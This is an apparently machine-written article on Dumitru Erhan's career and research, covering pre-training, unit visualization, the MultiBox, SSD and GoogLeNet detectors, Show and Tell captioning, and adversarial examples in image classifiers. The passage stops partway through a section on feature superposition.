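# Dumitru Erhan's career and research, from Montréal to Google DeepMind

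## Education and doctoral research in Montréal, to 2012

Dumitru Erhan is a machine-learning researcher from Moldova who has studied how neural networks learn and how they recognize, describe and generate images and video. In 2026 he was a senior research director at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and co-lead of its video generation model Gemini Omni, according to AI Engineer's conference profile, *Dumitru Erhan*. He began researching deep networks at the Université de Montréal, where he studied why one training method worked so well and what the elements inside the networks respond to.

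### Units, layers and training

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and usually passes the sum through a curve such as the sigmoid, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the raw input, such as the grey levels of an image's pixels, and each later layer takes in the activations of the layer before it. Layers between the input and the final answer are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them is called deep.

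Training means finding weights that keep the network's error low. The network starts with random weights and processes a labelled example, such as a picture of a handwritten 7 with the answer "7". A formula measures the error in the output. The gradient of that error shows how it would change if each weight moved slightly. The training program uses the gradient to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this for thousands or millions of examples. The error is like a landscape with many valleys, where training always moves downhill and the valley it reaches depends on where it started.

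Researchers then measure the error on examples the network has not seen. This test error can be high even when the training error is low, because a large network can fit chance patterns in its training examples. Methods for reducing this overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights, are called regularization, and they often raise the training error slightly.

### From Chișinău to Yahoo Labs

According to AI Engineer, Erhan spent his childhood in Chișinău, the capital of Moldova, and went to Germany to study computer science and electrical engineering at International University Bremen, where he completed his bachelor's degree in 2004. He then moved to Montréal for a master's degree, which included a drug discovery project with AstraZeneca.

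Drug companies test large numbers of chemical compounds against biological targets, such as receptor proteins, but they have few results to learn from when a target is newly discovered. To address this shortage, Erhan, L'Heureux and colleagues (2006), in *Collaborative Filtering on a Family of Biological Targets*, borrowed a technique from systems that recommend films, treating targets as viewers, compounds as films, and a compound's measured activity as a rating. They gave each model plentiful data on related targets and a small fraction of the data on the target of interest, then tested it on the rest. JRank, a ranking method based on measures of similarity between pairs of targets and compounds, outperformed a neural network both when the models learned from one target and when they learned from several.

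Erhan stayed in Montréal for his doctorate with Yoshua Bengio, a central figure in the revival of neural networks. A speaker's biography from those years, attached to the talk *Understanding Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-training*, lists research internships at Helsinki University of Technology, the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, Microsoft Research Cambridge and Google. His thesis, Erhan (2011), has the same title as the talk. A library record and Neurotree's *Dumitru Erhan*, an entry in a database of academic lineages, both date it to 2011. The thesis consists of three articles: a test of deep networks on data that vary in many ways at once, a long study of pre-training, and an attempt to show what a trained network has learned.

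In 2011 and 2012 he worked at Yahoo Labs on federated search, which meant improving how Yahoo ranked different kinds of results on one search page. His dblp page, *Dumitru Erhan*, also lists a 2012 paper with Miroslav Dudík, John Langford and Lihong Li on contextual bandits, problems in which a system chooses an action and learns only that action's reward.

On his personal website, Erhan mentions Google Photos first and the research team Google Brain afterwards, but doesn't give the year he joined Google. He left Yahoo in 2012, and his first papers with the Google researchers Christian Szegedy and Alexander Toshev came out in 2013, so he joined Google in one of those two years.

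### Why pre-training helps

Until 2006, researchers did not know how to train networks with many fully connected layers efficiently. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues then showed that it helped to train the layers one at a time on unlabelled data (unsupervised pre-training) before training the whole network on the labelled task (fine-tuning). In 2007, Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues pointed out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures on Problems with Many Factors of Variation* that early tests had relied on simple problems such as digit recognition, and they went on to try harder ones.

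A layer can learn without labels in several ways. With a denoising auto-encoder, the program sets a random selection of an image's pixels to zero and trains the layer to reconstruct the original. The layer can only do this well if its units detect regularities in the images, such as the strokes that make up digits. The program then freezes the layer and trains the next one in the same way on the frozen layer's activations. Another building block, the restricted Boltzmann machine, learns a probability model of its input, and a stack of such machines forms a deep belief network.

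By 2009 it was clear that unsupervised pre-training worked, but nobody had settled why. In *The Difficulty of Training Deep Architectures and the Effect of Unsupervised Pre-Training* (2009), Erhan, Manzagol and colleagues began to vary the networks' depth, their capacity and the number of examples. In the full study, *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues compared several explanations. Erhan was the first of its six authors and did part of the work at Google Research. His co-authors were Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville, Pierre-Antoine Manzagol and Pascal Vincent in Montréal, and Samy Bengio at Google.

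One explanation was that pre-training merely leaves the weights at a convenient size. Yoshua Bengio and others had suggested in 2007 that it improves optimization by starting the network near deeper minima of the training error, so that training reaches a lower error. Erhan and his co-authors favoured regularization, in which pre-training confines the network to a region whose solutions work better on new examples, even if the training error there is no lower, or is higher.

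Earlier comparisons had used one random start or a handful. The team used up to 400 for each kind of network on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. With pre-training, the test error fell steadily as the network grew from one hidden layer to four, but performance got worse at five. Without pre-training, the error rose after two layers, results varied more between starts as layers were added, and networks with five layers failed to train at all.

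To test whether weight size was the explanation, the researchers pre-trained a network, recorded the distribution of weights in each layer, and drew new weights at random from the same distributions. The new weights had the same distribution of sizes as the pre-trained ones but were no longer coordinated with one another. The test errors on MNIST, in per cent, with standard deviations over random starts, were as follows.

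| Starting weights | 1 hidden layer | 2 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 1.81 ± 0.07 | 1.77 ± 0.10 |
| Random weights with pre-trained sizes | 1.94 ± 0.09 | 1.69 ± 0.11 |
| Pre-trained weights | 1.41 ± 0.07 | 1.37 ± 0.09 |

With two layers, pre-training reduced the error by 0.40 percentage points, or about 40 fewer mistakes per 10,000 images. Matching only the sizes of the pre-trained weights reduced it by 0.08 points, which is within the noise, and increased the error with one layer. The benefit therefore comes from how the weights fit together.

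Optimization and regularization imply different results for training error, and the evidence mostly favoured regularization. When the team compared networks at the same training error, the pre-trained ones had consistently lower test error. In a 2007 experiment that had supported optimization, Bengio and his co-authors restricted the top layer to 20 units and found lower training error with pre-training, but they stopped training early. When Erhan and colleagues repeated the experiment and trained the networks for longer, the pre-trained ones ended with higher training error and lower test error.

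If pre-training acts as an extra constraint, it should harm small networks, which have little capacity to overfit, and help large ones. The researchers tested this with layers of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 units. Pre-training hurt the small networks and helped the large ones, which is hard to explain if it only makes low training error easier to reach. But it differs from ordinary regularizers, since standard penalties on large weights gave a much smaller gain on MNIST.

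Results with more data challenged the regularization account. Ordinary regularization matters less as examples accumulate, because a network becomes less likely to fit chance patterns. The team therefore tested pre-training on InfiniteMNIST, which supplies a practically endless stream of digits by distorting the originals, and ran 2.5 million unsupervised updates followed by 7.5 million supervised ones. The advantage of pre-training did not shrink. In a one-layer network, pre-training also lowered the error on the training examples, as the optimization account predicts. In a shorter conference paper of the same title, Erhan, Courville and colleagues (2010) likewise described the role of pre-training as predominantly regularization, with a more nuanced picture when data are virtually unlimited.

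Erhan and his co-authors reconciled the two results through the order of events in training. Early steps enlarge the weights, and larger weights make the landscape more rugged, so the network soon settles into one basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which descent leads to the same valley. Later examples rarely move it out. Because pre-training comes first, it strongly influences which basin the network settles into, however many labelled examples follow.

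They expressed this as a prior, a probability assigned to weights before labelled training begins. Let basin *k* have volume *v*ₖ, and let *π*ₖ be the probability that pre-training lands in it. Weights *θ* inside that basin then have prior density *P*(*θ*) = *π*ₖ/*v*ₖ, and the implied penalty is −log *P*(*θ*). Suppose there are two basins, each of volume 1. Random starts land in either with probability 0.5, so both carry a penalty of 0.69. If pre-training lands in the first basin nine times in ten, the penalties become 0.11 and 2.30. The formula is only an illustration, because nobody can calculate the volumes and probabilities for a real network.

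In one of two further experiments on this mechanism, the team followed 50 networks with pre-training and 50 without, comparing their outputs on the whole test set throughout training. The two groups' outputs started in different regions and stayed there, with the pre-trained group occupying a much smaller region. In the other experiment, the researchers divided a run of ten million examples into ten blocks, replaced one block at a time with fresh examples, and measured how much the final network's outputs varied over ten such draws. Examples at the beginning influenced the result more than most later ones, and pre-training reduced the variation. The last examples also had a strong influence, which the researchers attributed to a step size that never shrank.

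The evidence for regularization is strongest on ordinary MNIST, where it comes from hundreds of random starts. The evidence that the benefit persists with unlimited data is weaker, because the InfiniteMNIST results come from a single random start per setting. With a single hidden layer, pre-training lowered the training error even on ordinary MNIST, which did not fit the regularization explanation, and the authors needed an additional hypothesis to account for it. They conceded that other data sets might lead to different conclusions. All of theirs consisted of small images of digits or simple shapes.

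Layer-by-layer pre-training largely fell out of use within a few years, once better activation functions, better starting weights and larger labelled data sets allowed researchers to train deep networks directly. Pre-training in a broader sense is now the main stage in building large language models. These models first learn to predict text, with all their layers trained together, and then learn particular tasks.

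### What a unit responds to

Pre-trained networks have lower error rates, but error rates do not show what the networks have learned. A unit in the first layer has one weight per pixel, so one can display its weights as a picture, which often resembles a stroke or an edge. A unit in the third layer has weights on other units, so its weights cannot be displayed this way. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), a technical report by Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent, offered a way to make a picture for such a unit.

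One could search a data set for the images that excite a unit most. But then one has to decide how many to keep, and work out what they have in common and which parts of them matter. The report instead treats the image itself as the thing to adjust. The network's weights *θ* stay fixed, and the program looks for the input *x* that gives unit *i* of layer *j* its highest activation *h*ᵢⱼ:

*x*\* = arg max *h*ᵢⱼ(*θ*, *x*), subject to ‖*x*‖ = *ρ*.

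The condition fixes the input's norm, its length as a vector of pixel values. Without it, the program could often raise the unit's activation (here, its weighted sum plus bias, before the sigmoid) just by making every pixel more extreme.

A first-layer unit with two inputs, weights (3, 4) and no bias has an activation of 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂. If inputs must have norm 1, (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives 4. The best input is the weights scaled to norm 1, (0.6, 0.8), which gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Gradient ascent finds it in small steps. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so one step of size 0.1 from (1, 0) leads to (1.3, 0.4). Scaling back to norm 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.04, and the next step reaches 4.56. In higher layers, the gradient changes from point to point, and the search could in principle end at many different local maxima.

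The team applied this activation maximization to deep belief networks and stacks of denoising auto-encoders, each with three hidden layers. They trained one set of networks on 2.5 million distorted digits of 28 × 28 pixels and the other on 100,000 natural image patches of 12 × 12 pixels. For each unit, the program started with random pixels and adjusted them until the unit's activation was no longer rising much. After every step, it rescaled the image to the average norm of the data. The program ran this process from nine random starts and kept the best result.

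Most starting points led to roughly the same image, which surprised the researchers because a third-layer unit's function can be very irregular. In the digit networks, the images grew more complex with depth, and some from the third layer looked like pseudo-digits. In the networks for natural images, higher units responded to gratings or corners. When the researchers fed each optimal image back into the network, it excited mainly the unit it came from. The first-layer weights of the deep belief network looked like those of a poor model of natural images, but the method revealed much more structure in the second and third layers.

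Erhan and his colleagues compared activation maximization with two other methods. The first, also new, works only for deep belief networks. It holds one unit at 1 and generates images from the network under that constraint. The samples resembled whole training examples, and their average for a digit network usually looked like one digit or two superimposed, which showed little about what that particular unit contributed. The second method, from Honglak Lee and colleagues, adds up the images for the units in the previous layer, weighted by the strength of their connections to the chosen unit. It is fast, but it leaves out the nonlinearities between layers and tended to recover only parts of what activation maximization found. Erhan's group judged the images from activation maximization the sharpest and most interesting, but acknowledged that they had compared the three methods by eye because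 they had no objective measure.

The method also failed on slightly larger image patches of 20 × 20 pixels, where the search no longer converged on a single answer. Erhan and his co-authors suspected that it had worked before only because digits and tiny patches are simple. They expected convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole image, to avoid this problem. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) later credited them with the technique and applied it to such networks trained to classify images.

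A single best image also leaves out the other inputs that strongly activate a unit. In the two-input example, moving from (0.6, 0.8) to (1.0, 0.5) leaves the activation at 5, so changes in that direction don't affect the unit. Follow-up work in 2010 examined this kind of invariance in the upper layers of real networks. In his talk on the thesis research, Erhan described new tools for displaying a unit's "invariance manifold", the range of changes to an input that leave the unit's activation largely unchanged, and for using it to compare kinds of pre-training. Both projects were based on the assumption that single units are the right thing to examine, which Erhan and other co-authors questioned a few years later.

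## Object detection and image captioning at Google, 2012–2016

At Google Photos, Erhan built neural networks to interpret photos and images on the web, and his website links to two overviews of that work, from 2013 and 2015. According to AI Engineer, he later worked on generating video at Google Brain. Neither source dates the move or describes the job Google hired him for. His papers from these years are mostly about detecting objects and captioning images, though he also worked on how tiny, deliberate changes to an image can fool an accurate classifier.

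### MultiBox and GoogLeNet

An object detector must find an unknown number of objects, of any size and in any position, whereas an image classifier gives one answer for the whole picture. In 2013, a common method was to run a detector over sub-images at every position and scale, usually with a separate detector for each class, so the amount of computation grew with the number of classes. Szegedy, Toshev and Erhan had tried training a network to output a mask of an object's area, but this took too much computation to repeat for many classes.

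In 2013, Erhan was first author of *Scalable Object Detection using Deep Neural Networks*, written with his Google colleagues Szegedy, Toshev and Dragomir Anguelov. The paper describes MultiBox, a method that separates finding objects from naming them. One network processes the whole image and outputs a fixed number of boxes, such as 100, without regard to class. Each box has four coordinates and a confidence between 0 and 1 that it contains an object. A second network then classifies the contents of the few boxes with the highest confidence.

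During training, the program has to decide which of the 100 boxes should account for which labelled object. It pairs each object with one box, choosing the pairing with the lowest total loss. If *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 when box *i* belongs to object *j* and 0 otherwise, the loss is

*F* = (*α*/2) Σᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ‖*l*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ‖² − Σᵢⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ log *c*ᵢ − Σᵢ (1 − Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ) log(1 − *c*ᵢ).

Here *l*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ are the coordinates of the predicted and true boxes, *c*ᵢ is the confidence, and *α*, set to 0.3, balances position against confidence. The first term moves paired boxes towards their objects, and the other two raise the confidence of paired boxes and lower it for the rest. Suppose an image has one object and the network outputs only two boxes. If the paired box has confidence 0.8 and the other 0.1, the confidence terms sum to 0.22 + 0.11 = 0.33. If the confidences are swapped, they sum to 3.91.

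The team got better results faster by first grouping the true boxes in the training data into typical positions and shapes. The program then paired objects with these typical boxes, and the network learned to correct the boxes.

Detection tests usually count a box as correct if its overlap with the true box, meaning the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. On Pascal VOC 2007, a standard test with 20 classes, ten MultiBox boxes per image found 45.3 per cent of the objects, against 42 per cent for an earlier method of proposing boxes. After classification, MultiBox had a mean average precision (mAP), which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct, of 29 per cent. Four rival methods scored between 29 and 33 per cent, though MultiBox was trained on a newer set of images. Its average precision ranged widely between classes,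 with 54 per cent for cats and 3 per cent for bottles.

On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, MultiBox gave a correct class and box within five guesses for 59 per cent of images. A network that predicted one box per class reached 61 per cent, but its output grew with the number of classes, and it could not mark two objects of the same class in one image. When the researchers supplied the true boxes, their classifier reached 83 per cent, so more of the errors came from locating objects than from classifying them. Detection took five to ten network runs per image, each using about a second of processor time. Erhan and colleagues hoped to locate and classify objects in a single run.

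Google's winning entry in the detection part of the 2014 ImageNet competition followed R-CNN, a method that proposes regions from cues such as colour and classifies each with a convolutional network. Google added 200 MultiBox boxes per image and used a new classifier, GoogLeNet. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), on which Erhan was seventh of nine authors, describes the network. GoogLeNet's building block, the Inception module, applies filters covering 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 positions side by side, along with a pooling step that summarizes neighbouring values, and joins the results. To save computation, 1 × 1 filters compress the input before the larger filters process it. In the first module, the input has 192 values at each position, and applying 32 filters of size 5 × 5 directly would take 192 × 25 × 32 = 153,600 multiplications per position. Compressing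 the 192 values to 16 takes 3,072 multiplications and the 5 × 5 filters then take 12,800, for a total about a tenth as large. The network was 22 layers deep but had a twelfth of the parameters of the 2012 winner. Seven networks, combined over 144 crops of each image, left the correct class out of their top five guesses for 6.67 per cent of images, against 16.4 per cent for the 2012 winner. One network with one crop had an error of 10.07 per cent. In detection, Google's entry reached an mAP of 43.9 per cent, nearly double the previous year's best of 22.6.

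### SSD

By 2015 the leading detectors were based on Faster R-CNN, in which one part of the network proposes regions and another classifies the features inside each. Faster R-CNN processed about seven images a second, too slow for live video. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) removed the proposal step. Wei Liu of the University of North Carolina was the first author and Erhan the third of seven. The full name, Single Shot MultiBox Detector, refers to MultiBox, the earlier detector it built on, whose loss the team extended to many classes.

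SSD starts with a fixed set of default boxes spread over the image. For each box, the network outputs a score for every class, a score for background, and four corrections to the box's position and size. It makes these predictions from feature maps, which are grids of activations in successive layers. Later maps are coarser, and each location in them depends on a larger part of the image, so SSD assigns small default boxes to earlier maps and large ones to later maps. For a 300 × 300 pixel image, the boxes add up as follows.

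| Feature map | Boxes per location | Default boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 38 × 38 | 4 | 5,776 |
| 19 × 19 | 6 | 2,166 |
| 10 × 10 | 6 | 600 |
| 5 × 5 | 6 | 150 |
| 3 × 3 | 4 | 36 |
| 1 × 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 8,732 |

A box of scale *s* and aspect ratio *a* has width *s*√*a* and height *s*/√*a*, so a box with a scale of 60 pixels and a ratio of 2 measures about 85 × 42 pixels. Every location has two squares of different sizes and boxes with ratios of 2 and ½. Locations with six boxes also have ratios of 3 and ⅓.

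In training, the program matches each labelled object to the default box that overlaps it most, and then to every other default box with an overlap above 0.5. This is easier to learn than MultiBox's pairing, because the network can give high scores to several overlapping boxes. The loss has two parts:

*L* = (*L*conf + *αL*loc)/*N*,

where *N* is the number of matched boxes and *α* is 1. The localization loss, *L*loc, compares the network's corrections with the ideal ones. If a default box is 60 pixels wide and the object's true box is 66 pixels wide and centred 6 pixels further right, the ideal corrections are 6/60 = 0.1 for position and log(66/60) ≈ 0.095 for width. The confidence loss, *L*conf, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right class, or to background for an unmatched box, added up over boxes. Since almost all of the 8,732 boxes are background, the program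 keeps only those with the highest loss, at most three for each matched box.

When the trained network processes a new image, it places many boxes on the same object. A final step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and discards others of the same class that overlap it heavily. Liu's team compared detectors on VOC 2007, processing one image at a time.

| Detector | mAP (%) | Images per second |
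|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.2 | 7 |
| YOLO | 66.4 | 21 |
| Fast YOLO | 52.7 | 155 |
| SSD, 300 × 300 pixels | 74.3 | 46 |
| SSD, 512 × 512 pixels | 76.8 | 19 |

YOLO, the other single-pass detector, predicted only 98 boxes from a single feature map. SSD's abstract gives a speed of 59 images a second, which is for batches of eight. Liu and colleagues' 2016 conference version of *SSD* reported a lower accuracy at 300 × 300 pixels, 72.1 per cent.

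SSD was clearly faster than Faster R-CNN, but their accuracy is harder to compare because they were trained differently. SSD learned from heavily varied images, including random crops at many sizes, while Faster R-CNN used only the originals and their mirror images. Without the extra variation, SSD's score at 300 × 300 pixels fell from 74.3 to 65.5 per cent, well below Faster R-CNN's. Liu and colleagues did not know how much the same variation would help Faster R-CNN, though they expected it to help less. Using one feature map instead of six, with roughly the same number of boxes, also lowered SSD's score, to 62.4 per cent.

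SSD was weak on small objects. COCO was a harder test with a stricter measure, which averages over several overlap thresholds. On it, the 300-pixel version scored 5.3 per cent on small objects, compared with 7.7 for Faster R-CNN. The 512-pixel version scored 9.0 on small objects, compared with 41.9 on large ones and 26.8 overall. Shrinking some training images and placing them on a larger blank canvas later raised its overall score to 28.8.

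Current detectors are far more accurate. Kalfaoglu (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, presented a family of models that score between 40.9 and 57.5 per cent on COCO and take 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on a T4 graphics chip. They still work in a single pass but no longer need non-maximum suppression. The survey *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists SSD as suitable for mobile devices and robots. The newer challenge comes from general-purpose vision models that can find objects without task-specific training. The abstract for a July 2026 EuroPython talk, *Is Object Detection Dead?* (2026), proposed testing them against trained detectors on photographs of LEGO bricks.

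### Show and Tell

A list of objects and boxes leaves out what the objects are doing and how they relate. Earlier captioning systems typically detected objects and inserted their names into sentence templates. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev et al., 2014) presented a network trained to generate the sentence itself. Oriol Vinyals was the first of its four authors and Erhan the last, and all four worked at Google.

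Vinyals and his co-authors borrowed the design from machine translation, where one recurrent network converted a sentence into a list of numbers and another generated the translation from those numbers. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. They replaced the first recurrent network with a convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet images. For the second, they used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose gates control how much memory to keep, how much new input to add, and how much to output.

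The LSTM receives the image once, before the first word. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the image and the words so far. The probability of a sentence *S* for an image *I* is the product of these:

*p*(*S*|*I*) = ∏ₜ *p*(*S*ₜ|*I*, *S*₁, …, *S*ₜ₋₁).

Training maximizes the logarithm of this probability for captions written by people. If the network gives the three words of "a dog runs" probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and the end-of-sentence marker 0.5, the sentence has probability 0.02 and a loss of −log 0.02 ≈ 3.9. To write a new caption, the program keeps the 20 most probable partial sentences at each step, then chooses the best complete one. Keeping only the most probable partial sentence lowered the scores by about two points.

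The main score was BLEU, which measures how many of a caption's words, or short runs of words, also occur in captions that people wrote for the same image. Show and Tell scored 59 for single words on a set of Pascal images, where the previous best was 25 and people scored 69. Some of that gain came from using a deep network to process the image, which the earlier system had not done. On the Flickr30k dataset, Show and Tell raised the best single-word score from 56 to 66, while people scored 68. On the COCO dataset, it scored 27.7 for runs of up to four words, while people scored 21.7.

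This does not mean its captions were better than people's. If a reference caption is "a man holding a cat", then "a man holding a dog" matches four words out of five, even though it names the wrong animal. When the team asked people to rate captions for accuracy from 1 to 4, the network's captions for Flickr8k, a smaller photo set, averaged 2.37 and human ones 3.89. BLEU also did not measure originality. Of the network's top choices, 80 per cent were sentences already in its training data, though about half of its 15 best candidates for an image were new.

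Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) reported in a follow-up, also titled *Show and Tell*, that an improved version had tied for first place with a Microsoft Research team in a 2015 competition on COCO. They released the code. By then Zemel, Bengio and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, had added attention, which lets the network use different parts of the image as it generates each word. General models that process both images and text have since taken over captioning and many other tasks. The share of papers on such models at the computer vision conference CVPR rose by 5.7 percentage points in a single year, according to 雷峰网's *CVPR 2026终极盘点*, a Chinese review of the 2026 meeting.

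### Test-of-time prizes

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* won the 2025 Longuet-Higgins Prize, which honours CVPR papers from ten years earlier, and IEEE Computer Society (2025) named Erhan among the recipients. *Show and Tell*, from the same 2015 conference, is not among the winners listed in IEEE Computer Society's *Longuet-Higgins Prize*. MultiBox, a 2014 paper, is not listed either, and the prize for that year's papers went to R-CNN. Baby Talk, the template-based captioning system that Show and Tell outscored on Pascal by 59 to 25, won in 2021.

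Faster R-CNN, SSD's main rival, received a test-of-time award from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2025). SSD appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) in 2016, which made it eligible for that conference's Koenderink Prize in 2026. A team led by Fei-Fei Li won the prize, according to 网易's *ECCV 2026 开幕* (2026), a Chinese report on the opening ceremony. More than one paper can win in a year, so SSD may also have won, but this is unconfirmed.

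## Adversarial examples and tests of explanation methods, 2013–2019

By 2013 image classifiers were accurate, but it was unclear whether their individual units had their own meanings or how the networks would respond to slightly altered images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) examined both questions. Christian Szegedy was the first of seven authors and Erhan the fifth. Erhan later co-wrote two papers on whether methods for explaining a network's decisions are reliable.

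### Single units and random directions

Szegedy's team tested whether it makes sense to examine single units, as activation maximization does. They picked out the images from outside the training set that most activated a given unit, then did the same for random combinations of units.

If *φ*(*x*) is the list of activations in a layer for image *x*, the search for unit *i* is

*x*′ = arg max ⟨*φ*(*x*), *e*ᵢ⟩,

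where *e*ᵢ is a list with 1 in position *i* and 0 everywhere else. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, which here leaves only the activation of unit *i*. For a random combination, a list of random weights *v* replaces *e*ᵢ. Suppose a layer has two units, and image A produces activations (5, 0) and image B (3, 4). The first unit ranks A ahead, by 5 to 3. The combination *v* = (0.6, 0.8) gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 5, so B comes first. Geometrically, each unit is an axis in the space of activations, and *v* is some other direction in that space.

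The researchers tried this on a convolutional network trained on MNIST digits and on AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The digits that most activated a single unit shared a feature, such as a diagonal stroke. The digits that scored highest in a random direction looked just as closely related, sharing, for example, a loop at the lower left. The photographs used with AlexNet gave the same result. Szegedy and his co-authors concluded that the information lies in the space of activations as a whole, and that single units don't reveal it any better than random directions do.

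They judged the groups of images by eye, and the groups might look coherent simply because similar images produce similar activations throughout a layer, so the top images in almost any direction will resemble one another. The experiment therefore shows that a coherent set of top images is poor evidence that a unit is special, but not that all directions are equally meaningful. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues measured how well units matched labelled concepts such as objects and textures. When they replaced a layer's units with random combinations of those units, far fewer matched a concept.

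Many researchers now look for particular directions instead of studying single units. They call a property that a network represents a feature, and they call it superposition when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, an image classifier that distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes using only 512 numbers. The directions for so many features have to overlap, and one unit usually contributes to several. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 units in a small language model into more than 4,000 directions, which were mostly easier to interpret than the units. The 2013 doubt about reading networks one unit at a time has held up well, unlike the claim that random directions are as easy to interpret as units.

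### Small changes that cause errors

The second finding became much better known. A change too small to notice does not turn a picture of a bus into a picture of an ostrich, so one would expect an accurate classifier to ignore it. Szegedy and his colleagues searched for changes that a classifier does not ignore. For an image *x* with *m* pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier *f* and a wrong label *l*, they looked for the smallest change *r* that produces that label:

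minimize ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* and *x* + *r* ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The last condition keeps every pixel value valid. The exact answer is hard to compute when the network is deep, so the program instead minimized *c*‖*r*‖ + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*), where the loss is low when the network gives the wrong label *l*. The constant *c* sets how much the size of the change counts, and the program tried different values of *c* to find a small change that still produced the wrong label.

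A classifier with two inputs shows why an optimized change affects the score more than a random change of the same size. Suppose it answers "yes" when 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ is above 3. The input (0.6, 0.5) scores 3.8. Moving it by (−0.096, −0.128), a distance of 0.16, lowers the score to 3 and changes the answer to "no". Moving it the same distance at right angles, by (0.128, −0.096), leaves the score unchanged. In an image with thousands of pixels, nearly all random directions are almost at right angles to the one that changes the score most.

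The team tested networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, and a network with about a billion parameters trained on some 10 million images from YouTube. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried. For AlexNet, the typical change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital picture. Such changes made AlexNet classify every altered image they displayed as an ostrich. On MNIST, changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51 per cent correctly.

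The researchers expected such changes to depend on accidents of training and so not to fool a different network. They split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained networks A and B on the first half and C on the second. A and C each had two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. The team then altered test images to fool one network and tested the others on them, with these error rates in per cent.

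| Images altered to fool | Size of change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.062 | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| B | 0.059 | 6.25 | 100 | 5.1 |
| C | 0.058 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 100 |
| None (random noise) | 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| A | 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| B | 0.1 | 96 | 100 | 22 |
| C | 0.1 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

The smallest changes that fooled a network trained on one half of the training data caused errors on only 5 to 8 per cent of images in networks trained on the other half, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for noise. These rates are modest, but the changes move an image only just across the first network's decision boundary. When the researchers enlarged the changes to 0.1, the error rates rose to between 22 and 50 per cent, while noise of that size had almost no effect. In a separate test of six networks trained on the same images, changes designed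 to fool one network caused errors in another at rates ranging from 2 to 87 per cent. All these figures come from MNIST and from networks without convolutional layers.

Adversarial examples were also useful in training. When the team kept adding fresh ones to the training data of a small MNIST network, its test error fell below 1.2 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent using a standard penalty on large weights. The error fell only when they also altered the activations passed between layers.

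### Competing explanations

Szegedy and his co-authors suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" close to nearly every image. These pockets are so improbable that a test set almost never contains an example from one. The paper compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which are everywhere on the number line although a randomly chosen number is almost never rational. Szegedy and his co-authors said they did not know how common the pockets were.

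They also calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers could magnify a change in its input. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000. A limit that large allows adversarial examples but does not prove that they exist, whereas a small enough limit would rule them out. The calculation does not explain why the same changes fool different networks.

Goodfellow and Szegedy, who had both worked on the 2013 paper, soon took a different view. With Shlens, they argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that adversarial examples can be explained without rare pockets, because networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. For example, if a unit has 784 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, changing each pixel by 0.05, up or down to match the sign of its weight, raises the sum by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92. If the pixels are instead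 changed up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel and the sum typically changes by about 0.14. Different networks learn similar weights for the same task, which would explain why changes that fool one network can also fool others. The 2013 results fit this account, since fooling a linear classifier with no hidden layers took an average change of 0.062, and fooling networks with two hidden layers took 0.058 and 0.065.

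In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial changes exploit real patterns in the data. Some patterns help predict the label but are too faint for people to notice, and a tiny change can reverse them. As evidence, they trained a network on adversarially altered images, each labelled with the wrong answer that the change had produced. The labels looked wrong to people, but the network still classified many unaltered images correctly.

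Recent work connects this question to the overlapping directions inside networks. When features overlap, the reading for feature *j* is its own activation plus some interference from the others:

*a*ⱼ + Σᵢ *a*ᵢ⟨*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩, with the sum taken over *i* ≠ *j*.

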